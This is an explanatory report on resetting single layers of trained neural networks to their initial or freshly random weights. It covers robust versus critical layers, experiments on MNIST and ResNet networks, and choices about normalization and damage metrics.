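# Resetting Single Layers of Trained Neural Networks: Robust and Critical Layers

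## What it means to reset a layer, and why researchers tried it

To reset a layer, researchers take a trained neural network and replace that layer's weights with random ones, either the exact weights it had before training or a new random draw. They leave every other layer's trained weights in place and measure the network's accuracy without training it further. The change in accuracy indicates how much the network depended on that layer's trained weights.

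Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) introduced the experiment in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, first posted in February 2019 and later published in a journal under the same title (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2022). They found that some layers of large trained networks can be reset to their starting weights with almost no loss of accuracy, while resetting others leaves the network guessing at random. Which layers can be reset without much loss depends on the network's architecture and on how hard the task is for a network of that size.

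### Layers, weights and training

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of ten possible labels. It gets there in steps, and each step is a layer. A layer takes in a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$, and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each result:

$$z = \sigma(Wx)$$

A common choice for $\sigma$ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. For example, if a layer's matrix has the rows (1, −2) and (0.5, 1), the input (1, 1) gives (−1, 1.5). The ReLU turns this into (0, 1.5), which becomes the next layer's input. Without the nonlinearity, a stack of layers could do no more than one layer can, because multiplying by two matrices in a row is equivalent to multiplying by a single other matrix.

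In a fully connected layer, every input has a weight for every output. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small grid of weights at each position in the picture. A 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights. In *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019) call one such linear step, without its nonlinearity, a "module", partly because some networks have steps that run side by side rather than in a single stack. A reset changes only the linear part, since a ReLU has no weights to replace.

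In a network of $D$ layers, $\theta_d$ denotes the weights of layer $d$. Before training, these weights have starting values $\theta_d^0$, drawn at random from a distribution $P_d$ that depends on the layer's type and its number of inputs and outputs. Typically $P_d$ is a narrow spread around zero, narrower for layers with more inputs, so that values don't grow or shrink too much as they pass through a deep network.

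Training then adjusts the weights by gradient descent to reduce a loss function, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. The algorithm computes which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step in those directions, and repeats. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent, uses a small batch of examples for each step. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch. Experimenters save a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint, after each epoch. Checkpoint 0 is the untrained network, and checkpoint $T$ is the finished one, with weights $\theta^T$.

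How good is the finished network? Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the standard definitions. For a classifier $f$ and a training sample $S$, the training error $L_S(f)$ is the fraction of examples in $S$ that $f$ gets wrong. The true risk $L_{\mathcal{D}}(f)$ is the probability that $f$ gets a new example wrong, where the new example comes from the same unknown source $\mathcal{D}$ as the training data. The generalization gap is the distance between them:

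$$|L_{\mathcal{D}}(f) - L_S(f)|$$

Researchers can't compute the true risk directly, so they estimate it with the test error, which is the error on examples they kept out of training. With ten equally common labels, a network that guesses at random has a test error of 90%, called the "chance level". A badly chosen reset can raise a trained network's test error to that level.

Some networks have two further components that affect how a reset plays out. One is the residual block. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) defines it by the equation

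$$y = F(x) + x$$

where $F$ is a short run of ordinary layers. With two layers, as *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) writes it out, $F = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$. The added $x$ travels around those layers on a skip connection. If someone scrambles $W_1$ and $W_2$, the block still passes on its own input, with the output of the scrambled layers added on top. In a plain stack there is no such detour, and everything downstream depends on what comes out of the reset layer. Some blocks have to change the size of their input, and there the skip connection has a weight matrix $W_s$ of its own, so that $y = F(x) + W_s x$. Experimenters sometimes reset a whole block in one go and treat it as the "layer."

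The other component is batch normalization, from *Batch Normalization* (2015). It keeps the numbers entering each hidden layer on a steady scale by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. During training the network computes both from the current small batch of examples, as *Normalization Propagation* (2016) explains, and at evaluation it normally uses running averages from training. Resetting an earlier layer changes the numbers but not these averages, so accuracy can fall partly because the two no longer match. Zhang and colleagues left batch normalization out of their main experiments for a broader reason. They wanted as few outside influences as possible on how the weights and the layers' outputs change during training.

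### The two resets

The finished network has the weights $(\theta_1^T, \ldots, \theta_D^T)$. To re-initialize layer $d$, the experimenter swaps $\theta_d^T$ for $\theta_d^0$, the weights of that layer at checkpoint 0, and evaluates the result. If the network has four layers and the second is the one to reset, the altered network is

$$(\theta_1^T,\; \theta_2^0,\; \theta_3^T,\; \theta_4^T)$$

To re-randomize layer $d$, the experimenter swaps $\theta_d^T$ for new weights $\tilde{\theta}_d$ drawn from the same distribution $P_d$. In the four-layer case that gives

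$$(\theta_1^T,\; \tilde{\theta}_2,\; \theta_3^T,\; \theta_4^T)$$

After recording the test error, the experimenter restores the trained weights and moves on to the next layer. A network with 20 layers therefore yields 20 altered networks for each kind of reset, each differing from the trained network in only one layer.

Re-initialization and re-randomization test different things, even though both set layer $d$'s weights to random numbers from the same distribution. The other layers began training alongside the particular numbers in $\theta_d^0$ and adjusted to them as layer $d$ gradually moved away, but they never adjusted to a fresh draw. If the network still performs well after layer $d$ is re-initialized but not after it is re-randomized, it doesn't depend on that layer's training but does depend on that specific set of random numbers. If it performs well after both, nearly any typical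 draw will do.

The experimenter can also load layer $d$ from a checkpoint $t$ partway through training, which shows by what point the layer had become good enough for the finished network. Chatterji and colleagues call this rewinding, with re-initialization as the special case $t = 0$, but Zhang and colleagues use "re-initialization" for a return to any checkpoint.

Retraining after the reset would distort the measurement, because the reset layer could relearn what it had lost or neighboring layers could adapt to its random weights. The final accuracy would then reflect how well the network recovers.

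A layer is robust if resetting it barely changes performance, and critical if resetting it does serious damage. The terms for robust layers vary between papers. The May 2019 version of *Are All Layers Created Equal?* uses "ambient," while the 2022 version uses "robust." Zhou, Guliani and colleagues (2021) kept "ambient" in their speech recognition study, *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training*. Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) use "auxiliary" in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* The more familiar meaning of "robust" in machine learning is that small malicious changes to an input do not fool the network. Having robust layers does not imply that a network is robust in this sense.

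"Robust" and "critical" are best read as the ends of a scale. Zhang and colleagues admit that no threshold for separating the two types of layer fits all models and tasks, but say the contrast in their own results was so sharp that they never had trouble telling them apart. Gavrikov and colleagues, who tested fifty differently trained copies of one architecture and scored the resets in another way, report that most layers lie somewhere between the extremes.

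### Resets that are followed by more training

A separate line of research also resets layers, often under the same name, and then carries on training. Alabdulmohsin, Maennel and Keysers (2021), in *The Impact of Reinitialization on Generalization in Convolutional Neural Networks*, write the general operation as

$$w \leftarrow (1 - s) \odot w + s \odot \eta$$

Here $w$ is the list of all the weights, $\eta$ is a list of new random values, and $s$ is a mask of zeros and ones that marks which weights to replace ($\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry). When the mask has ones on a single layer and zeros elsewhere, this is re-randomization, but Alabdulmohsin and colleagues then train the network again on the same data, over several rounds, so that it does better on new images. They found that it often does, particularly with small training sets. Even so, Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2023),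 in *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, note that few practitioners have adopted the technique.

Resets of this kind have had more attention in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and collecting rewards. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that such programs overfit to their earliest experiences and then fail to use later ones. To counter this, they re-initialized the last few layers from time to time while keeping the stored past experience. For one algorithm that plays Atari games, they reset the last of its five layers every 20,000 steps. On a simulated running task, where they reset the whole network, performance dropped after each reset and recovered within a few thousand steps.

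For Nikishin and colleagues that drop was a temporary drawback, but it is what the layer-reset test measures. A layer may well be critical even if a training method resets it repeatedly with good effect, since the method gives the network time to rebuild it. Work on these methods continues. *AltNet* (2025) addresses the problems that arise when a freshly reset network has to act before it has relearned anything, and *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether periodic resets help when the learning signal is noisy.

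### The question behind the experiment

Zhang and Bengio came to layer resets from an earlier puzzle about networks that have far more weights than training examples. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), they and three co-authors trained a small version of the Inception image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The network had 1,649,402 weights, or about 33 for each of the 50,000 training images. Without any of the usual aids against overfitting, it correctly classified every training image and 85.75% of the test images.

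Then they replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same architecture again. It still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance, because the random labels had no relation to the inputs. So the gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 percentage points with the true labels and about 90 with the random ones, although the number of weights was the same.

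Classical learning theory has trouble explaining this because it limits the gap by limiting how flexible the whole class of possible classifiers is. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the central result as a guarantee that, if the class is not too flexible, the gap will with high probability be small for every classifier in it at once, whatever the source of the data. Because the guarantee also covers data with random labels, any limit it sets on the gap must be at least 90 points there. That limit depends only on the class and the number of examples, so it is the same for the real labels. Something else must therefore explain the good performance on real data. A popular answer is that training favors simple solutions among the many that fit, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this still lacks a theorem linking an individual network's simplicity to a small gap.

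Researchers who pursue that answer study the particular network that training produced and ask whether it is simpler than its size suggests. Researchers already knew that trained networks have more weights than they need, because engineers can delete many of the weights, or train a much smaller network to imitate the large one, and lose little performance. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how this excess is distributed across the layers. They reasoned that the weights at checkpoint 0 contain no information about the training data, because they were set before training began. If resetting a layer to those weights does no harm, the network did not need the changes that training made to that layer, and it has fewer *effective* parameters than its nominal count. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) repeats this argument and uses the test to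 compare networks of similar capacity on tasks of different difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues show with a simple formula how this could help theory. Suppose a bound on the true risk depends on the number of weights $m$ and the number of examples $n$:

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(f) \le L_S(f) + B(m, n)$$

The penalty $B$ grows with $m$. If a fraction $\rho$ of the weights can return to their initial values while the training error rises by at most $\varepsilon$, the reset network $f'$ satisfies

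$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(f') \le L_S(f) + \varepsilon + B((1-\rho)m, n)$$

With a million weights and $\rho = 0.4$, the penalty is that for 600,000 weights. But the bound applies to the reset network, not the original. It also requires guessing well, before seeing the data, which layers will be robust, though Zhang and colleagues think the patterns are regular enough to guess from the architecture. If the fraction covers several layers, they must all tolerate being reset at the same time, which is harder than each tolerating it alone. Zhang and colleagues also concede that, for deep networks, bounds that count parameters are usually so loose that they permit any error rate. Reducing the count by 40% does not normally change that.

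## Running the test on a small network

The effect of resetting a layer is easiest to see in a small fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits, because it trains quickly and has only a few layers. The usual dataset is MNIST, which has 70,000 grayscale images of the digits 0 to 9, each 28 by 28 pixels, including 10,000 test images. Zhang and colleagues started with a network they call 3 × 256, which has three layers with 256 outputs each and a final layer that turns the third layer's outputs into ten scores, one per digit. Any of these four layers can be reset. The first takes in all 784 pixel values and holds 200,704 of the network's 334,336 weights, or 60%.

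### The procedure

The experimenter works through these steps:

1. Draw the starting weights and save them as checkpoint 0, before any training.
2. Train the network, and save all the weights again after every epoch.
3. Measure the finished network's error on the test images.
4. Overwrite one layer with its own weights from checkpoint 0, leave the other layers alone, and measure the error on the same test images.
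5. Do the same with that layer's weights from each later checkpoint, and once with a fresh random draw.
6. Put the layer's trained weights back and move on to the next layer.

Zhang and colleagues trained for 100 epochs. Saving every checkpoint would give 404 altered networks to evaluate, because each of the four layers can be reset to its weights from any of 100 earlier checkpoints or to one fresh random draw. This takes little compute, since each altered network only has to classify the test images once.

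Anyone who skips step 1 can recover checkpoint 0 only by regenerating exactly the same random numbers. Published models often come without checkpoint 0, which leaves only the fresh draw. For this reason, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) could use only fresh draws on several downloaded image and language models in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*. A programmer can also lose checkpoint 0 by storing a pointer to the live weights instead of a copy, because the "saved" weights then change during training.

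Zhang and colleagues trained the network using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and batches of 128 images. They divided the step size by five at epochs 30, 60 and 90. They left out weight decay for the same reason they left out batch normalization. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero throughout training, so even a layer the task didn't need would drift away from its starting values.

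### Reading the table of results

Zhang and colleagues arrange the errors in a grid with one row per layer. The first column holds the result of re-randomization. The next columns hold the results of loading the layer from checkpoint 0, checkpoint 1 and so on, up to the last checkpoint. A bottom row gives the error of the whole network at each checkpoint, with every layer loaded from the same epoch. For the 3 × 256 network on MNIST, the main columns look like this:

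| Layer | Fresh random draw | Checkpoint 0 | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Chance level | Badly damaged | Same as trained network |
| Layers 2, 3 and 4 | Chance level | Close to trained network | Same as trained network |
| Whole network | (no entry) | Chance level | Trained network |

Two parts of the grid help catch mistakes. Loading a layer from the last checkpoint changes nothing, so every entry in that column must equal the trained network's error. The whole network at checkpoint 0 is untrained, so it should score near chance. If it does well, the weights saved as checkpoint 0 are not the initial weights.

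Each layer's row reads from left to right. If the error is low from checkpoint 0 onwards, the finished network works without that layer's training. If the error starts high and drops at checkpoint 5, the finished network still works with the weights that layer had after five epochs.

A high error in the grid doesn't always mean that a layer had yet to learn useful weights, and the bottom row helps identify the exceptions. Suppose the finished network has a 20% error rate with layer 1 loaded from checkpoint 2, while the whole network had only a 5% error rate at checkpoint 2. The early weights can't be bad in themselves, because the network did better when it had them. The error rose because the other layers have since adapted to different layer 1 weights.

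In the 3 × 256 network, returning the first layer to its starting weights badly hurts performance, while returning any of the other three does almost no harm. Giving any of the four layers fresh random weights reduces the network's accuracy to chance. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a deeper 5 × 256 network, where test loss tracked test error.

### A hundred copies of a larger network

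Mason-Williams and colleagues repeated the test on a much bigger sample of 100 networks. They used the layer resets to check proposed statistics that are meant to measure how well trained a layer is from its weights alone. They trained the networks, each of size 5 × 512, on MNIST from different random starts. On average, the networks classified 96.8% of the test images correctly.

An earlier workshop version, *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2025), gives the layer sizes. "FC" means fully connected, and the figures after ± are standard errors over the 100 networks.

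| Layer | Inputs → outputs | Accuracy change after re-initialization (points) | Accuracy change after re-randomization (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC1 | 784 → 512 | −39.9 ± 0.9 | −86.9 ± 0.2 |
| FC2 | 512 → 512 | −6.3 ± 0.3 | −86.7 ± 0.3 |
| FC3 | 512 → 512 | −1.9 ± 0.1 | −86.6 ± 0.3 |
| FC4 | 512 → 512 | −1.4 ± 0.1 | −87.4 ± 0.4 |
| FC5 | 512 → 512 | −1.7 ± 0.1 | −87.0 ± 0.5 |
| FC6 | 512 → 10 | −7.0 ± 0.3 | −86.8 ± 0.7 |

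The right-hand column is uniform. A fresh draw in any layer leaves the network at chance level, with about 10% accuracy.

The values in the re-initialization column vary by degree, so the labels "robust" and "critical" describe them poorly. Mason-Williams and colleagues call FC1 critical and the other five layers robust, but elsewhere they group FC6 with FC1 because resetting either one changes the network's behavior more than resetting the other layers does. Even FC1 isn't critical in the extreme sense, since the network still classifies about 57% of the digits correctly with that layer reset.

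Losing a few percentage points of accuracy also looks less serious than it is, because the trained network makes so few mistakes. It misclassifies about 318 of the 10,000 test images. Re-initializing FC4, the most robust layer, raises that to about 456, a 43% increase. Re-initializing FC2 triples it to about 950, and re-initializing FC6 raises it above 1,000. Whether such a layer counts as robust depends on whether one looks at the remaining accuracy or the added errors.

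Individual networks differ more than one might expect from the small standard errors. With 100 networks, the standard deviation is ten times the standard error, so the damage from re-initializing a layer has a standard deviation of about 9 points for FC1 and less than 1 point for FC4. Testing a single network would therefore give a reliable figure for FC4 but only a rough one for FC1.

Zhang and colleagues considered whether the first layer stands out because gradients grow as the training algorithm passes them back from the output towards the input, which would make the earliest layers change the most. They doubted this because it should give a gradual transition from layer to layer, and they saw a sharp break after the first. They also found no obvious link between how far a layer's weights had moved and how robust it was. The 5 × 512 results weaken the argument from the sharp break, since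 losses of 39.9, 6.3, 1.9 and 1.4 points form a slope, though a steep one. However, FC6 doesn't fit the gradient explanation, because it is the layer nearest the output and resetting it causes a larger loss than resetting any of the four layers before it.

### Why the old random weights work and new ones don't

The network loses 2 points with FC3's old random weights and 87 with new ones, although both sets come from the same distribution. The explanation below, including its arithmetic, is an inference by this report's author from the layer sizes and starting distribution that Mason-Williams and colleagues report, not a result from their paper.

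Let $W^0$ be the starting matrix of a middle layer such as FC3, and let $\Delta$ be everything that training added to it. For an incoming list of numbers $h$, the trained layer computes

$$(W^0 + \Delta)h = W^0h + \Delta h$$

Re-initialization removes $\Delta h$ and keeps $W^0h$. Re-randomization removes both and puts $\tilde{W}h$ in their place, where $\tilde{W}$ is the new draw.

The term $W^0h$ is useful even though $W^0$ is untrained. Each of the layer's 512 outputs is an arbitrary weighted sum of its inputs, but together these sums keep most of what distinguishes one input from another. Similar inputs give similar outputs, and very different inputs usually give different outputs. This is called a random projection. During training, the later layers learned to use this projection. For example, FC4 might have come to treat a high value in output 37 of FC3 as evidence that the digit is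 a 7.

A fresh matrix is also a random projection, and it passes on about as much information. But its output 37 is a different weighted sum with no special connection to sevens, so FC4 applies the wrong weights to it. Shuffling the rows of $W^0$ would cause the same problem without losing any information. The layer would compute the same 512 sums in a different order, and FC4 would apply the wrong weights to nearly all of them.

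The distances involved point the same way. Mason-Williams and colleagues draw each weight uniformly from between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the layer's number of inputs. For $n = 512$, the average square of a weight is $1/(3 \times 512)$. The layer has $512^2$ weights, so its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) is about

$$\|W^0\| \approx \sqrt{\frac{512^2}{3 \times 512}} = \sqrt{\frac{512}{3}} \approx 13.1$$

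For two independent draws the average squared differences are twice as large, which puts them about 18.5 apart:

$$\|\tilde{W} - W^0\| \approx \sqrt{2} \times 13.1 \approx 18.5$$

Suppose training moved the layer's weights by a distance of 3. Re-initialization would then change them by 3, while re-randomization would change them by nearly 19, even though the new random values come from the same distribution as the initial ones.

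The direction of a change matters as well as its distance. The random matrix spreads its effect over all directions, so an input of length 1 comes out with a length of about $\sqrt{1/3} \approx 0.58$. A trained change with a norm of 1 could produce an output of length 1 for the same input, if all of it were aligned with that input. A small $\Delta$ can therefore affect the output more than a much larger $W^0$. FC1, for example, has the same calculated starting norm of 13.1, because its larger number of weights exactly offsets their narrower range, yet re-initializing it lowers accuracy by 40 points.

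Two measurements by Mason-Williams and colleagues fit this explanation. They counted how often a unit was active on a test image in either the trained layer or the reset layer, but not both. This disagreement was low after re-initialization and high after re-randomization, and accuracy tended to be lower when disagreement was higher (a rank correlation of −0.78, averaged over the layers). Much of that correlation probably comes from the wide gap between the two kinds of reset, so it is weaker evidence of a link between disagreement and accuracy within either kind.

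They also tried a hybrid reset, in which they drew fresh weights for a layer but gave each one the plus or minus sign of the corresponding weight at checkpoint 0. The layer's output came closer to the trained layer's, and the network recovered some of the accuracy it loses after an ordinary fresh draw. Mason-Williams and colleagues connect this with the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large untrained network already contains small subnetworks that could match its full accuracy if trained alone. They suggest that the signs mark out such subnetworks and that training doesn't change them dramatically.

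The result may arise simply because the hybrid layer is largely the old random projection. Two independent draws have a correlation of zero, but copying the signs raises it to 0.75 and halves the distance between them, from 18.5 to 9.2 (again the author's calculation). One would expect later layers to work better with the hybrid for that reason alone. To show that the signs themselves matter, an experimenter would have to compare the hybrid with weights that have the same correlation but were produced another way, for instance by blending the old weights with new ones.

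### Wider networks and harder pictures

Zhang and colleagues next varied the width of their fully connected networks (the number of outputs per hidden layer). For each width, they trained five networks from different random starts, re-initialized one layer at a time, and averaged the damage over all layers except the first. On MNIST, the average damage shrank as the networks got wider.

Zhang and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10, which has as many classes as MNIST and about as many training images, but is much harder. The upper layers again became more robust with width, though the effect was less pronounced. They caution that it is hard to compare the same network's robustness across the two tasks directly, partly because fully connected networks make far more errors on CIFAR-10. A 5-point drop in accuracy there removes a larger fraction of the network's correct answers than it would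 on MNIST, but increases its errors by a smaller fraction.

They interpret this to mean that a large network leaves much of its capacity unused on an easy task. On this view, every layer of a narrow network has to contribute to the answer, while in a wide network it is enough to train the bottom layer, and the layers above it can serve as random projections. A harder task requires more of the layers, which would explain why the effect is weaker on CIFAR-10.

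Research on how far weights move during training suggests another way to read the same results. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, trained networks with four hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured the distance between the starting and final weights. As the networks got wider, this distance mostly stayed the same or fell, with at most a slight rise at very large widths. *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (2024) reports that the distance decreases slowly with width on rotated versions of MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

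The norm of the starting weights grows with the square root of the width. With the starting range that Mason-Williams and colleagues used, a hidden layer has a norm of about 9.2 at width 256 and 18.5 at width 1,024. If training moves both layers equally far, the wider one's relative change is half as large. *Information in Infinite Ensembles of Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks* (2019) explains that the relative change approaches zero as the width approaches infinity, although the network still learns.

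It can do so because many tiny changes add up. When each layer changes very little, the network's output is approximately a linear function of those changes:

$$f_{\text{trained}}(x) \approx f_{\text{start}}(x) + c_1(x) + c_2(x) + \dots + c_D(x)$$

Here $c_d(x)$ is the contribution from the change in layer $d$. Re-initializing that layer removes only this term. If six layers contribute equally, the network keeps five-sixths of what it learned, and the correct digit will still have the highest score on most images. Each layer would then count as robust, even though it contributed a sixth of what the network learned.

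This may not describe the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained, which were far from infinitely wide. Equal shares also can't explain why the first layer is so much more sensitive than the rest. Still, a harmless reset doesn't prove that a layer's training was unused, because the other layers may have been enough without it. Resetting several robust layers at once could help distinguish the two explanations. The network should still work if their training was unused, but if each layer supplied a share, the losses should add up until the network fails.

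## Choosing the layer, the replacement weights and the score

An experimenter has few decisions to make with fully connected networks like those in the last section, because each layer is one weight matrix and there are no normalization layers. In a larger network, the experimenter has to decide how much to reset at once, what weights to replace it with, how to treat normalization and how to measure the damage. Any of these decisions can make a robust layer look critical, or the reverse.

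### One matrix or a whole block

The choice of unit matters most in ResNets, the image networks built from residual blocks. ResNet-50 has 54 weight matrices: three convolutions in each of its 16 blocks, four convolutions on skip connections, the first convolution and the final linear layer. Zhang and colleagues reset each block as a whole, which leaves only 18 units to test. Gavrikov and colleagues reset the convolutions one at a time, as did Chatterji and colleagues, who wanted every unit to be a linear transformation. A block isn't one because it contains a ReLU.

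Resetting one matrix at a time shows more precisely where a network depends on its training than resetting a whole block does. In an 18-layer ResNet, Chatterji and colleagues found one critical matrix, the second convolution in the first block of the network's second stage. Resetting most of the other matrices to their starting values hardly affected the training error. Resetting whole blocks might have identified the same block as critical, but it couldn't have shown which matrix was responsible.

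Resetting whole residual blocks and resetting single convolutions can also lead to opposite conclusions. Zhang and colleagues found that residual blocks that tolerate being reset to checkpoint 0 also tolerate being reset to new random weights. Mason-Williams and colleagues re-randomized single convolutions in a downloaded ResNet-34 that correctly classifies 73.3% of test photographs from the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. Accuracy fell to 2.5% on average when they reset the first convolution of a block, and to 36% when they reset the second.

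Because of the skip connection, resetting a whole two-layer block may do less harm than resetting half of it. If only the first matrix is random, the trained second matrix receives inputs it was not trained on, and the block adds the result to its input at roughly its normal magnitude. If both matrices are random and their weights are small, the block adds only a little noise. The opposite can also happen, where the network tolerates resetting either matrix alone because the other is still trained, but fails when both are reset.

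Besides resetting different units, these two studies used different networks. Zhang and colleagues trained their own, mostly without batch normalization, while Mason-Williams and colleagues downloaded an already trained model. A fair comparison would reset whole blocks and single matrices in the same trained network.

### The replacement weights

Checkpoint 0 is the better choice where it exists, because re-initializing a layer from it undoes only the layer's training. For a downloaded model, a fresh random draw is often the only option, but a failure is then harder to interpret than a success. If the network fails, as the 5 × 512 network does for every layer, it may have depended on the layer's training or only on the layer's original random values.

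In some networks the two resets give nearly the same result. Mason-Williams and colleagues ran both on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, whose developers published its starting weights. The intact model predicts the next piece of text in Wikipedia articles with 47.7% accuracy. For each of the four kinds of matrix they tested, the average accuracy after the two resets differed by about 1 percentage point or less. For the most sensitive kind, it was 33.3% with the starting weights and 32.2% with new ones. One possible reason for the similarity is that skip connections run around these matrices.

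A fresh draw also has to have the right scale. The uniform range that Mason-Williams and colleagues used for the 5 × 512 network is the default in the programming library PyTorch, and it gives the weights of a layer with $n$ inputs a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3n}$. Kaiming initialization, another common scheme, uses $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{\sqrt{2/n}}{\sqrt{1/(3n)}} = \sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$$

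Resetting a Kaiming-initialized layer with PyTorch's default therefore produces weights that are 2.4 times too small. In a residual block, such weights add less noise to the block's input, so the layer looks more robust than it should. Other architectures use different rules. Many EfficientNet layers, for example, scale their starting weights by the number of outputs, according to *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022), an experimental study of untrained image networks. Gavrikov and colleagues avoided this mismatch by using the same initialization as each training method.

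An early checkpoint is a poor substitute for a missing checkpoint 0. Zhang and colleagues found that for many layers of ResNet-50 networks trained with batch normalization and weight decay, resetting to checkpoint 1 did more damage than resetting to checkpoint 0, although one would expect weights trained for an epoch to suit the finished network at least as well as untrained ones. In a grid of results, such a layer's error starts low, jumps at checkpoint 1 and falls again later. An experimenter who saved the first copy after epoch 1 would wrongly call these layers critical.

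Zhang and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Early in training, aggressive learning may cause large changes in the weights or in the normalization statistics. Later, once the network classifies most training examples correctly, training may gradually rebalance the layers into a more robust state. On CIFAR-10, some layers were farther from their starting weights after one epoch than at the end of training. The connection was less clear on ImageNet.

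### Normalization layers

Batch normalization usually follows a convolution. At evaluation, it transforms each of the convolution's output channels $a$ by the formula

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{a - \mu}{s} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation stored during training, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained weights. An experimenter who resets the convolution must decide whether to reset these four numbers too.

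Batch normalization usually starts with $\mu = 0$, $s = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which make the output $y$ equal to the input $a$. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* points out that an untrained network with these values behaves as if it had no batch normalization. In a trained network, resetting them would remove scaling that later layers depend on. Gavrikov and colleagues do not reset batch normalization, "to avoid signal propagation issues", such as values that grow or shrink too much as they pass through the network.

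Leaving batch normalization unchanged has a drawback, because its stored statistics describe the old convolution's output. Suppose the trained convolution's output on one channel has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. Batch normalization stores these values and uses them to produce a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After the reset, the random convolution's output has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which the old statistics turn into a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.25. If a ReLU comes next, it sets practically every value to zero. The random convolution may have passed on plenty of information about the picture, but the ReLU removes it, and the layer looks critical because the stored statistics are outdated.

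To check for this, an experimenter can recompute $\mu$ and $s$ by running training images through the altered network, without changing the weights, and then measure accuracy again. If accuracy recovers, outdated averages caused the damage. Because this step uses data, the results should include accuracy both before and after it. Transformers usually have layer normalization, which computes a new mean and standard deviation for each input, so it has no stored averages to go out of date.

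Testing networks without batch normalization avoids the problem, but those networks are less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, its error rate was 34.8% without batch normalization or weight decay and 25.0% with both. They still saw a pronounced contrast between robust and critical layers when they used both.

Researchers who test attribution maps face the same decision. An attribution map marks the parts of an input, such as pixels in a photograph, that most influenced a network's prediction. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test that randomizes a network one block at a time, from output to input, without restoring earlier blocks, and compares the maps along the way. A map that hardly changes can't depend much on what the network learned.

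Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights "and other trainable variables", which would include $\gamma$ and $\beta$ but not the running averages. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) uses a version of the test that is closer to the convention of Gavrikov and colleagues. It re-initializes the convolutions and linear layers but keeps the trained normalization layers, so even its "fully randomized" network is still partly trained.

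### Accuracy, loss and changed outputs

Accuracy depends only on whether the correct label gets the highest probability. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is $-\ln p$ for an image whose correct label gets probability $p$. Computing either score requires knowing the correct labels.

Gavrikov and colleagues compare the network's outputs before and after the reset. For each image, they take the list of probabilities $p$ from the trained network and the list $q$ from the altered one, and compute the cosine distance:

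$$1 - \frac{p \cdot q}{\|p\|\,\|q\|}$$

This is 0 if the two lists are the same and 1 if they have no overlap. The layer's score is the average over all images. It requires no labels and, unlike accuracy, counts cases where the network replaces one wrong answer with another.

A calculated example shows how the three scores differ. In it, the trained network gives the correct digit a probability of 99% and divides the rest evenly among the other nine.

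| Output after the reset | Top label | Loss | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on the correct digit | Correct | 0.01 | 0 |
| 60% on the correct digit | Correct | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| 10% on every digit | Tie | 2.30 | 0.68 |
| 99% on one wrong digit | Wrong | 6.80 | 1.00 |

The cosine distance barely changes when the network's confidence drops from 99% to 60%, so it isn't a good measure of lost confidence. It also depends on the number of classes. A network that gives every class the same probability scores 0.68 with ten classes but 0.97 with ImageNet's 1,000, although it has failed equally in both cases.

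Mason-Williams and colleagues measured several kinds of damage in their hundred 5 × 512 networks. These are the averages after re-initialization:

| Layer | Accuracy change (points) | Loss change | Images that keep the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC1 | −39.9 | +1.226 | 57.4% |
| FC2 | −6.3 | +0.285 | 91.7% |
| FC3 | −1.9 | +0.297 | 96.2% |
| FC4 | −1.4 | +0.317 | 96.8% |
| FC5 | −1.7 | +0.364 | 96.3% |
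| FC6 | −7.0 | +0.522 | 91.0% |

Resetting FC4 changes the predicted label of 3.2% of the test images, or about 320 out of 10,000, but reduces the number of correct answers by only about 138, so the layer looks almost unaffected if only accuracy is measured. The other changes either cancel out, with one image becoming correct for each one that becomes wrong, or replace one wrong digit with another.

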